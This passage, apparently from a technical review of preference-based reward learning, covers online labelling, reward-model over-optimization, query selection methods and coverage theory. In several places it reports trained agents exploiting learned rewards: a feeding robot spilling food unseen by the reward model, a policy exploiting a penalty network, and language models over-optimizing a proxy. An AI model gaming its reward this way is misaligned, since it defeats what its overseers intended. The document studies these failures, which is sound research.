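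More labels of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. As the number of labels increased from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% on the feeding task, but only from 0% to 1% on the itch task. On HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the smallest dataset produced a misidentified reward, but the larger ones produced rewards that roughly agreed with the true one. A larger dataset seems to be enough when the right feature is easy to isolate, but not when the reward depends on several conditions at once, as it does in the itch task.

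Tien and colleagues also varied what the reward model could observe and how reliable the labels were. Removing features irrelevant to the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success on the feeding task from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth while spilling what was on it. An oracle that chose according to the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Its labels produced much worse agents than perfect labels did, although test accuracy hardly changed. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that it is safe to stop labelling.

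### Fifty rounds that left the error in place

In an appendix, Tien and colleagues tested whether online gathering would repair mistakes like the spoon behind the head. It seems that it should, since any labeller who saw the spoon there would object, but the policies stayed poor even though test error stayed very low. The researchers began with a reward model and a policy trained on the offline data. They took ten trajectories from the latest policy, and the oracle compared these with one another and with all the offline trajectories. They then added the new labels to the old ones, trained the existing reward model and policy a little further, and repeated the cycle 50 times.

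A shortage of later labels can't be the explanation. With the smallest offline set of 40 trajectories, each round would have added 445 labels to the initial 780, for a total of more than 22,000 new labels. With the larger sets, new labels would still have outnumbered the initial ones by at least three to one.

The way the models were updated may have mattered more. In each round, the reward network continued from its existing weights for ten passes over the data, so it may have stayed close to its first solution, much as the early trees did. The policy also continued from its existing weights, and a robot that has learned to spin its arm may keep spinning long after the reward for it has gone. We would see low test error and poor behaviour in either case. Training a new agent on the final reward could have shown whether the reward or the policy was at fault. The paper, which is presented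 as a preliminary exploration, shows that online labels don't guarantee a correction, but it doesn't show what prevented one.

They also tried to keep the agent's behaviour close to the behaviour in the labelled data. They trained a network to distinguish them, and subtracted a penalty when the two looked different. Performance got worse at every penalty strength they tried, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the penalty network as well.

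### Rewards that work for one agent only

The learned reward may still contain errors even when the agent ends up behaving well. In the HalfCheetah experiment by McKinney and colleagues, the rewards learned alongside the best original agents were the worst for training new ones. In an example run with 8 million steps of practice, the labelled segments mostly had high true rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they were spread over the whole range. Later labels seem to correct the errors that the current agent still encounters and can leave others uncorrected.

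In a small grid world with a single goal, however, extra practice did not significantly harm the new agents, although by one measure the learned reward moved further from the true one. The HalfCheetah reward is very simple, so the results may not carry over to harder tasks.

A reward that misleads untrained agents does no harm if the developer only wants to keep the trained agent and use it where it was trained. It is a serious problem if the developer wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different robot. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that produces only a good agent should be described as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, rather than as learning a reward function.

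### How far a fixed reward can take an agent

If labelling stops, further training eventually exploits the reward model's remaining errors. Stiennon and colleagues saw this effect, called over-optimization, when they trained summarizers too hard against one reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

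The gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. As the divergence grew further, the gold score levelled off or fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts that larger proxies and more labels reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

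A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In this setting, the limit came mainly from the reward model rather than the policy's ability to exploit it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the limit depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the starting model can't exceed

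σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to the current prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so the best one can do is to pick the best suitable response among those 2M. The maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

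If p is 1, the improvement is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousandfold increase in labels raises the maximum by less than 40%. The formula also suggests that the divergence at which training stops, K, should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Doubling the labels therefore justifies adding only about 0.7 to K. In experiments with up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this form of curve closely fitted the measured improvements.

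These results describe what happens when gathering has stopped. The bound assumes that whoever chose the pairs had no information about their rewards, and in the experiments one fixed model wrote all the responses. Online gathering violates the bound's assumption by design, because earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next responses. The slow growth is therefore a reason not to rely on a fixed reward for long, but we can't infer from it how quickly fresh labels would help.

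### Over-optimization across rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether new rounds of labels remove over-optimization. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model for four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, a new proxy learned from the labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. Over-optimization shrank from round to round and the gold scores rose. For most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

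Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a fixed-size sample. Part of this advantage must come from having more labels, since by the fourth round the full set was four times as large as a single batch. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of keeping old labels from the benefit of a larger dataset.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, though it discarded the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the previous round, or from a blend of earlier models, often failed to recover from early over-optimization. The reward models in this experiment always started afresh, so the early error must have survived in the policy. A corrected reward doesn't immediately undo what the policy has learned, particularly if the policy's responses have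 become so alike that it rarely produces a better one for the new reward to reinforce.

### When correction works

A later label can correct an error only if the error shows in behaviour that somebody labels. The hard landings in LunarLander were visible in this way, but a false reward in a place the agent never visits would not be. The labeller must also object to the behaviour. The people who labelled summaries for Ziegler and colleagues preferred copied sentences throughout, so more of their labels would only have reinforced the model's copying.

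Some labels must also be left to collect when the error appears. This may happen late in training, as it did in FoodLava and LunarLander, where the loose rewards caused trouble only once the agents were competent. Finally, the reward model and the policy must both still be able to change. The safest way to ensure this is to refit the reward model to all the labels and restart the policy, but restarting takes computing time, and a real robot would have to repeat its clumsy early behaviour.

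No experiment so far has tested these conditions separately. A good one could start several groups of agents with a reward model known to be wrong, such as the one that sends the spoon behind the patient's head, and give each group the same number of further labels at the same times. The first group's labels would describe the agent's own latest behaviour, the second group's would describe another agent's behaviour, recorded earlier and matched for skill, and the third group's would come from the original fixed set. If only the first group recovered, we would know that recovery depends on labelling the agent's own mistakes, not just on having more labels or more skilled examples.

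Within each group, half the reward models would continue from their existing weights and half would start afresh, and the policies would be split the same way. After the last label, every agent would train for equally long on the frozen reward, which would remove the main ambiguity in the two FoodLava runs. The researchers would then measure each agent's true performance and train new agents on each final reward, to tell whether poor performance came from a reward that was still wrong or a policy that hadn't caught up. An oracle could answer the queries at first. A version with people would need many labellers, assigned to the groups at random and unaware of which group they were in.

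## Whether choosing the queries saves labels

Later labels can correct a mistaken reward only if a labeller can see the mistake in the queries. An agent produces far more behaviour than anyone can judge, so a program that picks the most informative pairs should need fewer labels than one that picks at random. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 and found that it sometimes made the agent perform worse. Researchers have since devised more careful selection rules, but in papers from 2026 they still disagree about whether selection saves labels.

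### How much one label can teach

Suppose we describe each clip of the car by a single number, such as how far it moved towards the goal, and the reward is that number times an unknown weight w. Write z for the difference in this number between two clips. The difference in reward is wz, and the Bradley-Terry model turns it into the probability p that a labeller prefers the first clip. Let y be 1 if the labeller chooses the first clip and 0 otherwise. The label then pushes the estimate of w in proportion to (y − p)z, and the average square of that push is

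p(1 − p) × z².

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. It adds up over labels, and halving the typical error in w takes four times as much information. The table assumes a true weight of 1.

| Difference z | Chance of choosing the better clip | Information in one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

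A label gives little information when the clips are nearly identical, because z² is tiny, or when the preference is almost certain, because p(1 − p) is tiny. The most informative difference here is about 2.4, and one label on a pair with that difference gives as much information as about 175 labels on the pair in the top row.

With several features, z becomes a list of differences and z² becomes the squared length of that list. Suppose speed and smoothness each have a weight of 1. If clip A is 3 units faster and 3 units smoother than clip B, the labeller will almost certainly choose A, and the label carries 0.04 units of information. If A is 3 units faster but 3 units rougher, the clips have equal rewards, p is 0.5, and the label carries 4.5 units, about a hundred times as much.

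This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which labels on near-ties gave little information. That calculation measured how much a label reveals about which of two clips is better, whereas this one measures how much it reveals about the weights. The fast, rough clip is no better than the slow, smooth one, so no number of answers will show that it is. But the answers do rule out weights under which either clip would be clearly better.

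The same reasoning extends to neural networks, which have no fixed list of features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* approximates the network as linear near its current weights, so the feature difference becomes the difference in how the two clips' rewards respond to a small change in those weights. This difference is again multiplied by p(1 − p), so a label that the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes it.

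Because p depends on the weights the program is learning, the program's estimate of p is worst early in training, when each label matters most.

### Ignorance and indecision

A reward model may predict 50% because its training labels gave it no information about a pair of clips, or because it has learned that people find the two equally good. A new label is useful in the first case and mostly unhelpful in the second. One model's prediction doesn't distinguish the two cases, but comparing several models trained on the same labels can help. If they all predict 50%, that suggests the choice is close, but if some predict 5% and others 95%, the labels so far aren't enough to determine which clip people prefer.

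Expected information gain turns this into a formula:

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the binary entropy from the earlier calculation. The first term measures the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures how much of it would remain if we knew which model was right. The table applies the formula to two models.

| The two predictions | Entropy of the average | Do the models' votes differ? | Expected information gain |
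|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | No, both undecided | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 bit | Yes | 0.007 bits |
| 5% and 95% | 1 bit | Yes | 0.71 bits |

A rule that uses only the entropy of the average prediction can't distinguish these three pairs. Counting votes, a common way to measure ensemble disagreement, treats the second and third alike, although the models hardly differ on the second. Measuring the spread of the predicted probabilities, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids this.

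*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the distinction to language models with an explicit filter. For each pair, the program averages the entropy of the models' predictions and discards the pair if the average exceeds 0.6 (a 50% prediction has an entropy of 0.69). When the models agree, this removes every pair with a predicted preference between 29% and 71%. The program then looks for disagreement between the models on the remaining pairs.

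The filter has a weakness early in training. Reward models trained on few labels may all predict close to 50% because they haven't learned anything yet. Their average entropy is then high even for pairs that any labeller could decide easily.

### Optimism, experimental design and varied batches

A program that only reduces uncertainty may use labels on responses that no good policy would produce. Optimistic rules add a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated reward. This sum, called an upper confidence bound, favours responses that might be the best. Thompson sampling does something similar by randomly drawing one reward model from those that fit the labels and picking the response that this model scores highest.

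Suppose the plausible rewards are 0.5 to 1.5 for response A, −0.7 to 2.3 for B, and −2.2 to −1.8 for C. A search for the best response would compare A with B, since C is clearly worse. A rule that picks the most uncertain comparison would also choose A and B, because either could win. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, DeltaUCB, that picks B and C instead, because their rewards could differ by as much as 4.5. Its other rule, DRTS, adapts Thompson sampling by pairing a response that looks best under one random draw with a response that looks worst under another. Both rules are meant to give the language model a clear contrast to learn from.

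Experimental design treats labelling as an experiment to plan. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that most shrink the region of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both consider only how wide the plausible range for a pair is, not where it lies. If the difference in reward between two responses lies between 2 and 8, the first response is better whatever the exact value, so another label can't change the ranking. If it lies between −0.5 and 1, the range is much narrower but the ranking is still open. Their greedy rule therefore scores each pair by

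half the width of the range − the size of the estimated difference.

The first pair scores 3 − 5 = −2, the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the program asks about the second.

They show how many labels the greedy rule can save in an example with d separate features, where every weight is 1 except for one small weight ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs d/ε² labels to get every sign right, because it estimates every weight as precisely as the smallest one requires. The greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a small weight of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule.

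However, half of the greedy rule's 200 labels go to the one feature that hardly affects the reward. Trying to rank every pair correctly directs labels towards near-ties, where a wrong ranking reduces the agent's reward least. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained on it. Their other algorithm has a general guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for questions that didn't depend on earlier answers, so after choosing its questions adaptively, the algorithm has to collect answers to all of them again.

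Asking in batches raises another problem. The program must choose many pairs before it receives any answers, and the ten highest-scoring pairs may be nearly identical. Ten comparisons of fast, rough clips with slow, smooth ones would show how the labeller trades speed against smoothness, but not whether the labeller cares much about either. Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh addressed this for robots in 2018 by selecting varied batches. One of their techniques groups similar candidates and asks about the most central one in each group. A varied batch yields somewhat less information per question, but the labeller can answer all of it without waiting for the reward model to retrain.

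### Where selection saved labels

Melikidze and colleagues report the largest savings. They had 30 language models from 12 families each answer the about 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public collection. For every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large language model scored both to decide which was better. After each batch, they retrained the ensemble of reward models that guided the next choices. They then used each finished dataset to fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

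The table shows improvements over the starting model on a 100-point scale. The researchers treat differences as noise if they are below 0.8 points for the fine-tuned model or 2 points for the reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
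| Two likely winners, by Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always the same small and large model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Labeling 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better fine-tuned model than labeling 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, where about 40,000 selected labels matched the full set of unselected ones.

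But for fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain comparison did worse than choosing at random, and so did comparing two likely winners. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a search for likely winners often pairs two strong responses, whose difference gives DPO little to learn from. Choosing the most uncertain comparison ignores predicted quality, so it doesn't aim for a clear difference either. The fixed rule in the bottom row always pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's is better. It needs no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. These results suggest that the size of the quality gap mattered more for DPO than the reward model's uncertainty.

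The fixed pairing produced a far worse reward model than random pairs did, and its advantage in fine-tuning shrank sharply when the researchers replaced DPO with two other algorithms. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules in both tests, although random pairs also did well with the other algorithms once the dataset was large. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses another language model as judge. DRTS also led on mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness, but by less.

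These savings are in labels only. Thirty models have to answer every prompt before the program can select a pair. In the experiments, the judge had scored all the responses in advance so that the team could compare many rules.

*AERO* tests query selection on newly generated responses. In each round, the latest policy generates 20 responses to every prompt in a batch, and each reward model in an ensemble picks the response it scores highest. The program measures how much the picks differ for each prompt, finds the threshold that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones, and treats the two groups differently.

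1. For a high-disagreement prompt, it picks one response by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the response whose difference in reward from the first is most uncertain. It sends this pair to the oracle, a large reward model.
2. For a low-disagreement prompt, it picks the pair that the ensemble is most confident about, and the ensemble labels it.

The policy learns from both groups, but the ensemble learns only from the oracle's labels, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes.

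Across 30,000 oracle labels, this method had a higher win rate against the starting model than three alternatives, on language models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The alternatives were online DPO without selection; COPO, which adds an optimistic bonus for unfamiliar responses; and SEA, the closest earlier method, which also selects pairs by uncertainty. Its lead over SEA was the smallest, particularly on the 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison with COPO is less informative because the team adapted COPO to a setting it wasn't designed for.

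The lead over plain online DPO reflects both selecting queries and training the policy on extra pairs labelled by the ensemble instead of the oracle. A version that sent randomly chosen prompts to the oracle and used the ensemble to label the rest would separate the two effects. The same oracle supplied the labels and determined the win rate, so part of the win rate may reflect how well the policy had learned that oracle's preferences. To guard against this, Singhal, Huang and Fayek also ran AlpacaEval 2, where they describe their results only as competitive.

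Zhao and Jun report that their rules for choosing queries beat earlier ones on real and synthetic preference data, both in the accuracy of the reward model and in picking the best of several responses. This supports choosing queries when building a reward model. The support is weaker when the goal is a better policy, because their experiments measure rankings among existing responses, not the behaviour of an agent trained on the reward.

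### Where random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reaches the opposite conclusion for online DPO. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following tasks. They compared an adaptive rule for choosing response pairs with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The adaptive rule first kept the prompts on which the current policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the response pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO implies.

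Selection didn't consistently raise the win rate against the starting model. With Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, both methods won roughly 50 to 60% of comparisons. The result held when GPT-5-family models supplied the labels, so poor labels can't fully explain it. The researchers suggest that a modern language model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that any pair of its own responses is a reasonable example for adjusting its style.

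The one benefit of selecting pairs was that it seems to have kept some runs from collapsing, without making the successful runs better. Under weaker judges, some policies reached win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, was especially prone to this. When a safety reward model judged harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on these tests with random pairs but almost nothing with selected ones. The standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points, which suggests that a few runs collapsed while others were fine.

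Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. This slowdown is a strong objection to choosing queries when a machine supplies labels within seconds, but it matters less when each label takes an expert several minutes, because the program can do its calculations while the expert works. The study tested only one selection rule, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

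*Subspace Inference* measures the quality of the reward model separately from that of the policy. Its experiments use fixed recordings from 12 simulated tasks, including running robots, mazes and a robotic hand. Each reward model began with 8 labels and received another 60, on pairs chosen from a pool of 150,000 either at random or by expected information gain. Between 5 and 15% of the synthetic labels were wrong.

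Choosing the queries improved the fit of some reward models much more than others. For an ordinary ensemble of five networks, the gain was large and statistically clear. For the paper's own method, which tracks uncertainty in a limited number of directions, the gain was about a twelfth as large and could have been chance (p = 0.077). That method already fitted preferences well with random pairs, so its better learning procedure left less for selection to improve. When the selection rule was vote disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, selection no longer helped the two best methods.

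They then trained policies on the finished reward models. The models differed clearly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies performed similarly, and most came close to policies trained on the true reward. On most of the tasks, training with the true reward did better than training with a reward of zero, so irrelevant rewards don't explain the similar performance. More likely, all the reward models were good enough for a cautious algorithm that stays near the recorded behaviour, and further accuracy has little effect on which recorded actions the policy imitates.

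Another test used labels from many human annotators. No reward model fitted these labels well, and selection didn't beat random choice for any of the five methods. The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences. If half prefer fast driving and half prefer smooth driving, more labels comparing the two won't produce agreement, and a model that assumes a single set of preferences may keep selecting that comparison.

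### Queries about behaviour the agent has left behind

A reward model can also improve in areas that don't affect what the agent learns. Hu, Li and colleagues argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this explains why selecting queries cleverly often works little better than choosing them at random in simulated control.

Programs usually select queries from a store that, like the replay buffer, includes behaviour from earlier policies. Suppose the car used to spin in circles and now drives towards the goal but brakes too late. The reward models may disagree most about which of two old spins was worse. Labelling that pair would improve the reward model's overall accuracy, but it wouldn't teach the car when to brake.

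Hu and colleagues demonstrate this in a small navigation task with eight labels. Random and disagreement-based selection both mostly picked clips from places the current policy rarely went. Choosing only from recent clips produced a better agent. For a walking robot and two running ones, they also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the selected clips. The likelihood was low with the standard method, and restricting the queries to recent behaviour raised both it and the agent's performance.

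Their method, QPA, is the single-agent method Driss and colleagues used for comparison. It makes three changes to Lee and colleagues' 2021 method.

- It draws query pairs at random from the latest 10 trajectories on most tasks, instead of choosing them by disagreement from the latest 100.
- It takes half of each training batch for the agent from these recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay.
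- It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips that inherit the label, which gives the reward model more examples.

Hybrid replay is needed because an accurate reward doesn't immediately produce an accurate estimate of long-run value. Hu and colleagues' bound on the average error in the agent's value estimates therefore adds a second term to the one given earlier:

δ / (1 − γ) + α,

where γ is again the discount factor and α is the agent's own error in adding up the learned rewards. Recent queries reduce δ, the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour, and practice on recent steps reduces α. Errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the bound at all.

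The next table gives average true returns over five runs. All labels came from a perfect oracle.

| Task | Labels | Method of Lee and colleagues | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 140 | 499 | 648 | 812 |
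| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

On the first two tasks, QPA did better with 60 labels than the older method did with 140 or 150. On the four-legged robot, 600 labels did about as well as 1,000. On the humanoid, both methods nearly failed with 5,000 labels, so there was no such saving. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA's success rate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher, but this lead was small compared with the variation between runs.

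QPA includes all three changes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the queries. The test on the walking and running robots is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the queries and still saw a substantial improvement. In their wider ablation, the full gain required both recent queries and hybrid replay, while cutting up the clips usually helped.

Choosing recent queries can leave an agent stuck, because the error bound concerns the value of the current policy, while the agent improves by finding a different one. This happened to QPA in the navigation example of Driss and colleagues. Hu and colleagues tested whether broader queries would help by taking 20% or 50% of them from the whole store, and performance fell. Their test shows that querying the agent's old behaviour wastes labels, but it doesn't show whether exploring new kinds of behaviour would too.

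Misalignment also can't explain every disappointing result. Christiano and colleagues drew their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour, as did the online DPO experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, so the queries in both were already aligned with the policy. Those experiments do support Hu and colleagues' practical point that choosing randomly among fresh candidates is a strong method.

### Why the findings differ

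The model's prior knowledge is one possible cause. A simulated robot starts with none, so a badly chosen query can leave it with no guidance, while a language model starts out competent. Gemma-2B's fragile behaviour fits this explanation. However, Melikidze and colleagues obtained large gains with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, so a capable starting model doesn't by itself make selection useless.

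The range of candidates probably matters more. The adaptive rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* looks for large differences in predicted reward, much as DeltaUCB does, yet only DeltaUCB clearly beat random choice. DeltaUCB chose among responses from 30 models of very different ability, while the other rule chose among several responses from a single model, which are likely to be closer in quality. If every available pair is about equally useful, even a perfect rule can't save many labels. *AERO* is a partial exception, since it gained from a single policy's responses, but it also had extra pairs labelled by its ensemble.

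The labeller matters because most selection rules assume consistent answers from one set of preferences. All the clear savings here came from programs or language models acting as labellers. These savings may shrink with human labellers, because selection may give them the pairs they find hardest.

The result of a single experiment can reverse depending on how success is measured. Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain comparison gave a reward model at least as good as random choice did, but a worse fine-tuned model. In *Subspace Inference*, the reward models differed clearly, but the policies trained with them barely did. Selection may therefore save labels for training a reward model without saving them for training an agent.

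A decisive comparison would vary the candidate responses and the selection rule separately. One set of runs would draw candidates from the latest policy, and another would draw them from many models. Each set would compare random choice, expected information gain, and a search for large quality gaps. All runs would train the policy on the same number of pairs and use no machine-made labels, which would remove the main ambiguity in *AERO*. The researchers would repeat the runs with a weak and a strong starting model, use people as labellers, and have different people judge the final policies.

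They would also test each reward model on both random pairs and the latest policy's own responses. If selection improved accuracy only on the random pairs, misalignment would be the likely reason for any failure to improve the policy. If it improved accuracy on both but the policy didn't get better, the reward model was probably good enough already. Finally, the random-choice runs should receive extra labels that cost as much as the computing for selection, because a developer who skips selection can spend that money on labels.

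## What theory says about the behaviour that labels must cover

Even a program that chooses queries well can choose only among the behaviours it has. Theorists have worked out which behaviours the labels must cover for a learned reward to lead to a good policy. The requirement depends on how the agent treats behaviour that nobody has judged.

### Three routes to the goal

Suppose a car can reach its goal by three routes, A, B and C, and the recordings show only A and B. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times and prefer A 731 times, so under the Bradley-Terry model their rewards differ by 1. Comparisons identify only differences, so we can set A's reward to 0, which makes B's −1. C's reward doesn't appear in the loss, so a reward model that gives C a reward of 50 fits the labels as well as one that gives it −50. The reward the network gives C depends on the network's starting weights and on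 how much C resembles A and B.

Suppose that number is 1, and we know in advance only that C's reward is within 4 points of A's.

| Route | Estimated reward | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −1.14 | −0.86 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 4 |

A naive learner goes by the estimated rewards and takes route C, which may be very bad. A cautious learner compares the lowest plausible reward of each route and takes route A. This policy, called pessimism or optimizing a lower confidence bound, avoids the risk of taking C, but if C is the best route, the learner does not learn this.

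An online learner can drive route C and ask a labeller to compare it with A. If C's true reward is −3, the labeller will prefer A about 95% of the time, and a few labels will rule C out. If the reward is 2, the labeller will usually prefer C, and the learner gains a route it could not have learned from the recordings.

Coverage can be expressed as the largest ratio, across all behaviours, of how often a policy produces a behaviour to how often it appears in the labelled data. A low ratio means good coverage. If the data is half A and half B, the ratio is 2 for a policy that always takes A and infinite for one that always takes C. If 1% of the data showed C, the second ratio would be 100.

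### A best-fitting reward that never recovers

Even when the data contain enough information to find the best behaviour, a naive learner may miss it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with a four-action example, which we can retell with the car. The car loses 1 point for leaving the road and gains 0.1 for signalling.

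| Manoeuvre | Leaves the road | Signals | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

All the labels but one compare manoeuvres 1 and 2. The other compares 2 with 3, and there is a 27% chance that the labeller picks 2, the worse one. If that happens, the reward that best fits the labels (the maximum-likelihood estimate) counts leaving the road as good, so the agent chooses manoeuvre 1 or 2 and scores at least a point less than it would with manoeuvre 4. More comparisons of 1 with 2 can't correct this, because both leave the road. On average, the naive learner falls short of the best action by at least 0.1, however many labels of this kind it receives.

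A pessimistic learner subtracts a larger penalty from estimates that are more uncertain. The many comparisons of 1 with 2 give a precise estimate of the value of signalling, but only one label measures how much leaving the road lowers the reward. The penalty is therefore large for manoeuvres 1 and 2 and small for manoeuvre 4. With enough labels, the learner reliably picks 4, even though no comparison includes it.

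Zhu and colleagues prove a general guarantee for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Leaving out a correction for features that hardly vary in the data, with probability at least 1 − δ the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most

c × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × (coverage of the best policy).

Here c is a constant, d is the number of features, n is the number of labels, and γ gets smaller as the possible rewards get larger. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

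Coverage in this formula depends on features, so the data can cover a behaviour without containing it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The second is halfway between the other two, so comparing the first two also determines the reward of the third. If these were routes A, B and C, C's reward would have to be −2. This conclusion depends on the assumption about the features. If C also crosses a ditch, and no feature records ditches, the calculated reward will be wrong and its confidence interval will be too narrow.

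### Covering one good policy

Nobody can label every possible behaviour, so it matters whether the data must cover all policies or only a good one. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that covering one good policy is enough, for a much wider range of reward functions. Their method keeps every candidate reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then scores each policy using the reward function in this set that is least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. Because labels identify only differences in reward, the method measures each policy's reward relative to that of a reference policy.

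The resulting policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most

c × C × κ × √(ln(M/δ) / N),

where N is the number of labels, M is the size of the set of candidate rewards, C measures how well the data cover the target, and κ grows with the size of the rewards. The target need not be the best policy. If the reference is the recorded behaviour itself, the new policy will, with high probability, do at least as well as the recordings did on average. This is a useful promise for a hospital, which wants above all not to make treatment worse.

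However, the data must cover whole trajectories. Suppose the car passes two forks, and in every recording it turns left at exactly one of them. Each left turn appears in half the recordings, so each step of a policy that always turns left has a coverage ratio of 2, but no recording contains both left turns. If turning left gains g₁ at the first fork and g₂ at the second, the comparisons reveal only g₁ − g₂. The labels look the same whether both gains are 1 or both are −1, so they can't show whether always turning left is the best policy or the worst.

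Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps doesn't guarantee a good policy in general, no matter how many labels there are, even when the total reward is a sum over steps. The gap between coverage of single steps and coverage of whole trajectories can grow exponentially with trajectory length. If the recorded agent turns left at random half the time, the coverage ratio is 2 for a single left turn and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a trajectory of ten left turns.

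Asking people to compare single actions avoids this problem. Zhan and colleagues give a guarantee for such labels that needs only step-by-step coverage, provided the best action is usually clearly better than the others. But labelling becomes harder, because the labeller must judge each action by what would follow if the agent behaved perfectly from then on.

Choosing queries adaptively from a fixed set doesn't remove the need for coverage either. Pace and colleagues prove a guarantee for stored trajectories in which choosing pairs by uncertainty multiplies the coverage term by a factor of at most 1. On hard problems the factor may equal 1, which makes the guarantee no better than for random pairs.

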